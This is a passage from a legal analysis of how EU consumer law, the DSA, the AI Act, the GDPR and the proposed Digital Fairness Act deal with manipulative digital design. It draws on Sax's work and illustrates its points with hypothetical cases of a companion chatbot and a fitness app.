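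However, the proposal adds a requirement of harm. The UCPD's current general clause requires only a breach of professional diligence and distorted behaviour. Micklitz and colleagues explain that a harm condition would take account of the distinctive harms of digital markets. It would also give traders a new defence, unless courts treated the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself.

In their May 2026 brief on the planned Digital Fairness Act, Albert and colleagues repeat the proposal and go further, proposing to ban design that structurally subjects users to the provider's interests and undermines their autonomy. They argue that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay wear people down over time, so rules about individual decisions cannot deal with them adequately. The same criticism partly applies to Article 5a, because it still covers design only when it distorts decision-making.

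### Objections to universal vulnerability

The 2022 article reports the political theorist Alyson Cole's objection that calling everyone vulnerable obscures the needs of particular groups, so the word may no longer identify those who most need help. The legal scholar Norbert Reich would similarly keep vulnerability separate from the ordinary weakness of consumers. Helberger and colleagues reply that everyone can be vulnerable without being equally so. Anyone can be misled, but a user with technical knowledge runs a lower risk than a naive one, and different people respond to different tactics.

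This reply works better for the theory than for the draft law. Article 5a recognises that people differ, but gives no group additional protection. The exploitation ban does give some groups additional protection, because authorities do not have to prove a manipulative technique when the target is a child or a person in poverty. A general rule for all consumers could operate alongside a stricter one for listed groups.

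The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a business-backed think tank on data policy, has a more practical objection. It calls an open-ended concept of vulnerability a misstep for the Digital Fairness Act and would prefer lawmakers to define harmful practices more precisely. Sax and co-authors also want specific bans, in addition to a general clause. The 2022 article suggests, for example, banning the use of psychological profiles to put emotional pressure on people to buy something. That ban would fit the lonely user's case quite well, without anyone having to decide who is vulnerable. The remaining disagreement is about practices that nobody has thought to list, which a general clause could cover, but with less certainty for companies.

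The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert objects from the opposite direction, arguing in a November 2024 post for Transformative Private Law that the concept of digital vulnerability may entrench the existing market. The Commission's review of consumer law treats lost autonomy largely as a problem for competition, price transparency and trust. Reform on those terms would give consumers a fairer position in the market, but companies would continue to extract value from consumers' attention and data. Gellert asks whether lawyers could keep the concept but reinterpret it with a less market-centred idea of rationality.

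The 2022 article partly anticipates this criticism. It says that informing and empowering consumers will achieve little unless lawmakers also change digital markets, for example by opening up systems, fighting lock-in and abolishing data monopolies. Gellert's objection applies more strongly to Article 5a, under which the chatbot company could go on selling companionship to lonely people as long as it did not exploit them in a way that distorts their decisions and harms them. The 2022 article also acknowledges that anything more ambitious would face a legal limit, because the EU has the power to regulate the market but not society as a whole.

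## Consumer law, data protection and enforcement

The AI Act may not cover the fitness app or the companion chatbot because the harm to their users is too small. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it could still apply to them. Sax expects regulators to combine the UCPD, which does not mention manipulation, with laws that do, such as the AI Act and the DSA. However, Sax sees more promise in the UCPD than in the DSA's explicit ban.

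### Undue influence under the UCPD

The UCPD forbids misleading practices in Articles 6 and 7 and aggressive ones in Articles 8 and 9. Manipulation seems closer to misleading people, but Articles 6 and 7 deal almost entirely with the information a trader gives or withholds, and a trader can manipulate people without misinforming them. The companion chatbot, for example, states the price of its voice sessions correctly. A lawyer could argue that it omits important information by not telling users that it times its offers for moments when they are lonely, but disclosing this in small print would not change the practice.

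Sax therefore looks to the rules on aggressive practices, particularly the concept of "undue influence". Article 2(j) defines this as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer to apply pressure", with or without physical force, so that the consumer is much less able to make an informed decision. Sax argues that operators of digital choice environments hold such power almost by definition, because they can keep adjusting the environment to serve their own ends. Under Article 9(c), courts must also consider whether a trader exploited "any specific misfortune or circumstance". Sax writes that these provisions together contain most of the elements needed to cover manipulation.

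The full wording of Article 9(c) is stricter than the phrase Sax quotes. The circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and the trader must be aware of it. An ordinary lonely evening might not be grave enough. The chatbot company could also deny awareness if its software found the pattern and no employee looked at it. A court might answer that a company knows what its own system records and acts on, but Sax does not discuss this problem. But Article 9 only lists factors to weigh, so a court could find undue influence even if this factor is absent.

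According to Sax, no judgment of the Court of Justice explains manipulation in consumer law in detail, but two cases help show what counts as undue influence. In Orange Polska (2019), the Court accepted that influence can be undue if it makes consumers uncomfortable or confuses their thinking while they decide. A year earlier, an Advocate General, one of the Court's independent advisers, had proposed a narrower reading in Wind and Vodafone, in which pressure means "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will" and the consumer must have been forced into the contract. The Court's later judgment carries more weight than the opinion, which does not bind it.

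The fitness app's late-night message could pass the first test and fail the second. It makes discouraged users uncomfortable, but nobody forces them to subscribe. The chatbot fits neither test well, because a lonely user may welcome the offer and fully understand it.

Cases like this one support the doubts Sax reports from other scholars. Joanna Strycharz and Bram Duivenvoorde see potential in the rules on aggressive practices but question whether the wording can reliably capture subtle manipulation. Philipp Hacker has similar worries and argues that strongly manipulative practices breach Article 5 of the UCPD, the general clause requiring professional diligence. Hacker's approach needs no new legislation, but the directive defines diligence by reference to honest market practices and good faith, so a company could point out that its competitors all optimise their prompts in the same way.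 Duivenvoorde has proposed adding a separate provision on manipulative practices.

Regulators can also work around the missing definition. Sax gives the example of the Dutch consumer authority, whose 2023 guidance on the UCPD covers default settings, unconscious clicking and personalised targeting. A trader can follow such guidance without a theory of manipulation, though only for the practices it mentions.

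### Why Sax expects little from Article 25 DSA

Article 25(1) DSA looks like the more direct solution. Under this rule, an online platform must not build or run its interface so that it manipulates or deceives users, or in some other way leaves them less able to make a free and informed choice. The prohibition applies whether or not users are harmed.

But Article 25(2) DSA excludes practices already covered by the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, so the more effective the UCPD is against manipulation, the less is left for Article 25 to address. The DSA also never explains what manipulation is, so Sax expects Article 25 to have limited value. It may still matter outside dealings between traders and consumers, for instance when a marketplace manipulates the small businesses that sell on it.

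Article 25 DSA would probably not help with the two invented cases even without the exclusion. It applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and spread it to the public. Neither a private conversation with a chatbot nor a fitness app without a social feed fits that description.

In a later brief on the Digital Fairness Act (May 2026), Albert, Sax and colleagues take a somewhat different view. They call Article 25(1) DSA essential for regulating dark patterns, but criticise its unclear relationship with the UCPD. The two positions are compatible if the provision could be valuable but its exclusions currently prevent this.

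### How the AI Act's bans fit with the other laws

Consumer and data protection law still apply alongside the two AI Act bans. Under Article 5(8) of the AI Act, a practice that breaches another EU law remains illegal whether or not it meets the conditions of a ban. According to Recital 29, the bans complement the UCPD.

The Commission's guidelines also connect the manipulation ban to the DSA by treating dark patterns as a possible example of a manipulative or deceptive technique, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A dark pattern that breaches the DSA breaches the AI Act's ban only if an AI system deploys it and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The Commission also distinguishes the ban from the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes, which is much broader in scope.

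Other laws can also affect how an authority applies the bans. Recital 29 protects only lawful commercial practices, so if the fitness app's prompts were found to breach the UCPD, the company would lose one of its defences under the AI Act.

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, so it may apply before any manipulation takes place. The chatbot company needs a legal basis for inferring that someone is lonely, and must process the data fairly and transparently. These requirements could prevent the manipulation. But the GDPR offers less help when a company manipulates people with a design that is the same for everyone and uses little personal data.

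Data protection has only a small role in Sax's writing on these laws. The encyclopedia entry does not discuss the GDPR as a way to tackle manipulation. The 2024 article Sax wrote with Micklitz and others takes one idea from the GDPR, the duty to explain automated decisions meaningfully, and uses it to solve a problem of proof in consumer law.

### Fines and authorities

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the EU market comply with the rules, enforce the AI Act's bans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a fitness app company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €1.4 million.

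The Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision of the Act as "highly fragmented and decentralized", and the other laws add more authorities. The chatbot company might have to answer for the same nightly offer to a market surveillance authority about its AI system, a consumer authority about its sales tactics and a data protection authority about its profiling.

Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the Act creates no right to compensation. Article 11a UCPD gives consumers that right, so the UCPD is more useful to the lonely user who wants the €1,460 back, provided the user can prove what the company did.

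### Who should have to explain

That proof is hard to obtain, because the evidence lies in the company's software and test results. The current Article 12 UCPD helps only with factual claims. If a shop advertises the lowest price in town, a court can require it to prove this, and treat the claim as false if it does not. Micklitz and colleagues would apply similar reasoning to the design of digital services. Their draft of a new Article 12 has three steps:

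1. A consumer, consumer organisation or public authority presents enough evidence to make an unfair practice plausible. The authors want this threshold to be low.
2. The court must then order the trader to provide a "meaningful explanation" of the practice and, where necessary, to disclose evidence.
3. If the trader does not comply, the court presumes that the practice is unfair.

The trader would have to explain in plain language how the algorithm works and why it produced what the claimant observed, but would not have to reveal the algorithm itself. A trader who bought the software from someone else would have to get the explanation from the supplier. The trader could not refuse on the grounds of trade secrets, but the court would have to keep them confidential.

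The court would also presume that an unfair practice caused a consumer's loss if the loss is typical of that practice, unless the trader proves otherwise. This addresses the difficulty that Cohen and Leiser see in the AI Act, under which an authority must trace harm back to a technique inside a complex system.

If a consumer organisation collected records from 500 chatbot users and found that most offers arrive late at night, after long conversations, that would probably make an unfair practice plausible. The company might explain that its model learned when users are most likely to buy. This explanation would avoid the presumption, and the court would still have to decide whether such timing is unfair, but the organisation would now have an admission it could not have obtained from outside. The proposal therefore does more to improve access to evidence than to define manipulation.

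Albert and colleagues ask for more than an explanation in their brief. They want traders to demonstrate that their designs do not exploit digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also recommends that companies prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. According to *Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission asked for views on reversing the burden of proof where claimants have disproportionate difficulty in getting information.

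### The May 2026 brief

Better access to evidence would not satisfy Albert, Sax and Helberger, because they think existing laws apply the wrong test. Both the UCPD and Article 25 DSA focus on whether a trader impaired a particular decision. They see the problem as business models that profit from users' time, attention and money, which conflicts with users' interest in developing and exercising their autonomy. They regard dark patterns and addictive features as consequences of this conflict. They therefore propose banning design that structurally subjects users to the provider's interests, which they call "hostile and unfair design".

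Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA do cover design as a whole, requiring very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. Albert and colleagues find that three rounds of these assessments have rarely dealt meaningfully with engagement-driven design. Platforms preferred to write about "bad actors" who post harmful content. The two articles also don't give consumers rights they can enforce against a platform.

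This is a good reason to doubt self-assessment, but it does not show that a ban on hostile design would work better. "Hostile" and "structurally" are no easier to apply than "manipulative". Almost every commercial service tries to make money from its users, and the brief does not say at what point this becomes subjection. The brief partly makes up for this by also calling for a blacklist of specific practices, which would give companies clearer boundaries.

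The manipulation ban is open to the same criticism as the UCPD and the DSA, because it also depends on someone making a decision they would not otherwise have made. But neither the brief nor the 2024 proposals would amend it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, six months after the brief. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would repeal the UCPD, move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty obligations on digital practices. Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only twelve months after entering into force.

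The proposed Article 10 comes closest to what Sax has asked for. It forbids online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles that of Article 25 DSA, but it applies to every trader.

| | Manipulation ban, AI Act | Aggressive practices, UCPD | Article 25 DSA | Proposed Article 10, Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Traders | Online platforms | Traders with an online interface |
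| Mentions manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requires significant harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Applies | Applies | Applies, except where the UCPD or GDPR covers the practice | Proposal |

The proposal meets some of the brief's demands. It adds a blacklist of digital practices, which the Commission could later extend without a full legislative procedure. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) also welcome the proposal's clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. An endless feed could then be unfair even if the user never buys anything. This answers part of the objection to rules about single decisions, but a court would still have to treat months of scrolling as a series of choices to continue.

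The Commission was more cautious on addictive design. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the proposal mostly requires companies to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. The Commission had considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with users clicking through settings that companies have made inconvenient. A company might also cite its off switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation.

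The new test for vulnerable consumers covers age, disability, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues approve of the move away from fixed categories. The technology industry finds the test too broad, while other critics find it too narrow. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, but the chatbot's user might struggle to show that ordinary loneliness is grave enough.

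### The case for narrower reform

Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, presents the objections of CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. The association argues that the DSA, the GDPR and consumer law already cover dark patterns, addictive design and personalised advertising, and that the EU should enforce these laws consistently before adding to them. It expects several authorities to supervise similar practices under different laws. It also warns that companies would have to monitor users' behaviour and process sensitive data to recognise vulnerable customers.

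The privacy objection is weaker for a company that already profiles its users than for an ordinary shop that knows little about its customers. The chatbot has already inferred the loneliness it exploits, so the company behind it could comply by no longer using that inference. For personalised advertising and pricing, the proposal says that traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out.

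CCIA Europe also argues that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could prevent a service from reminding them to turn on two-step login. Lawmakers could solve this with an exception for security messages, but the example shows how a blacklist can prohibit helpful prompts along with harmful ones.

The argument for enforcing existing law first would be stronger if authorities found that law easy to use. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but notes that such design has spread because regulators must prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The 2024 proposal on proof could serve as a narrower reform on its own. It would make existing rules easier to enforce against companies that will not explain how their services work, without creating a new category of forbidden design.
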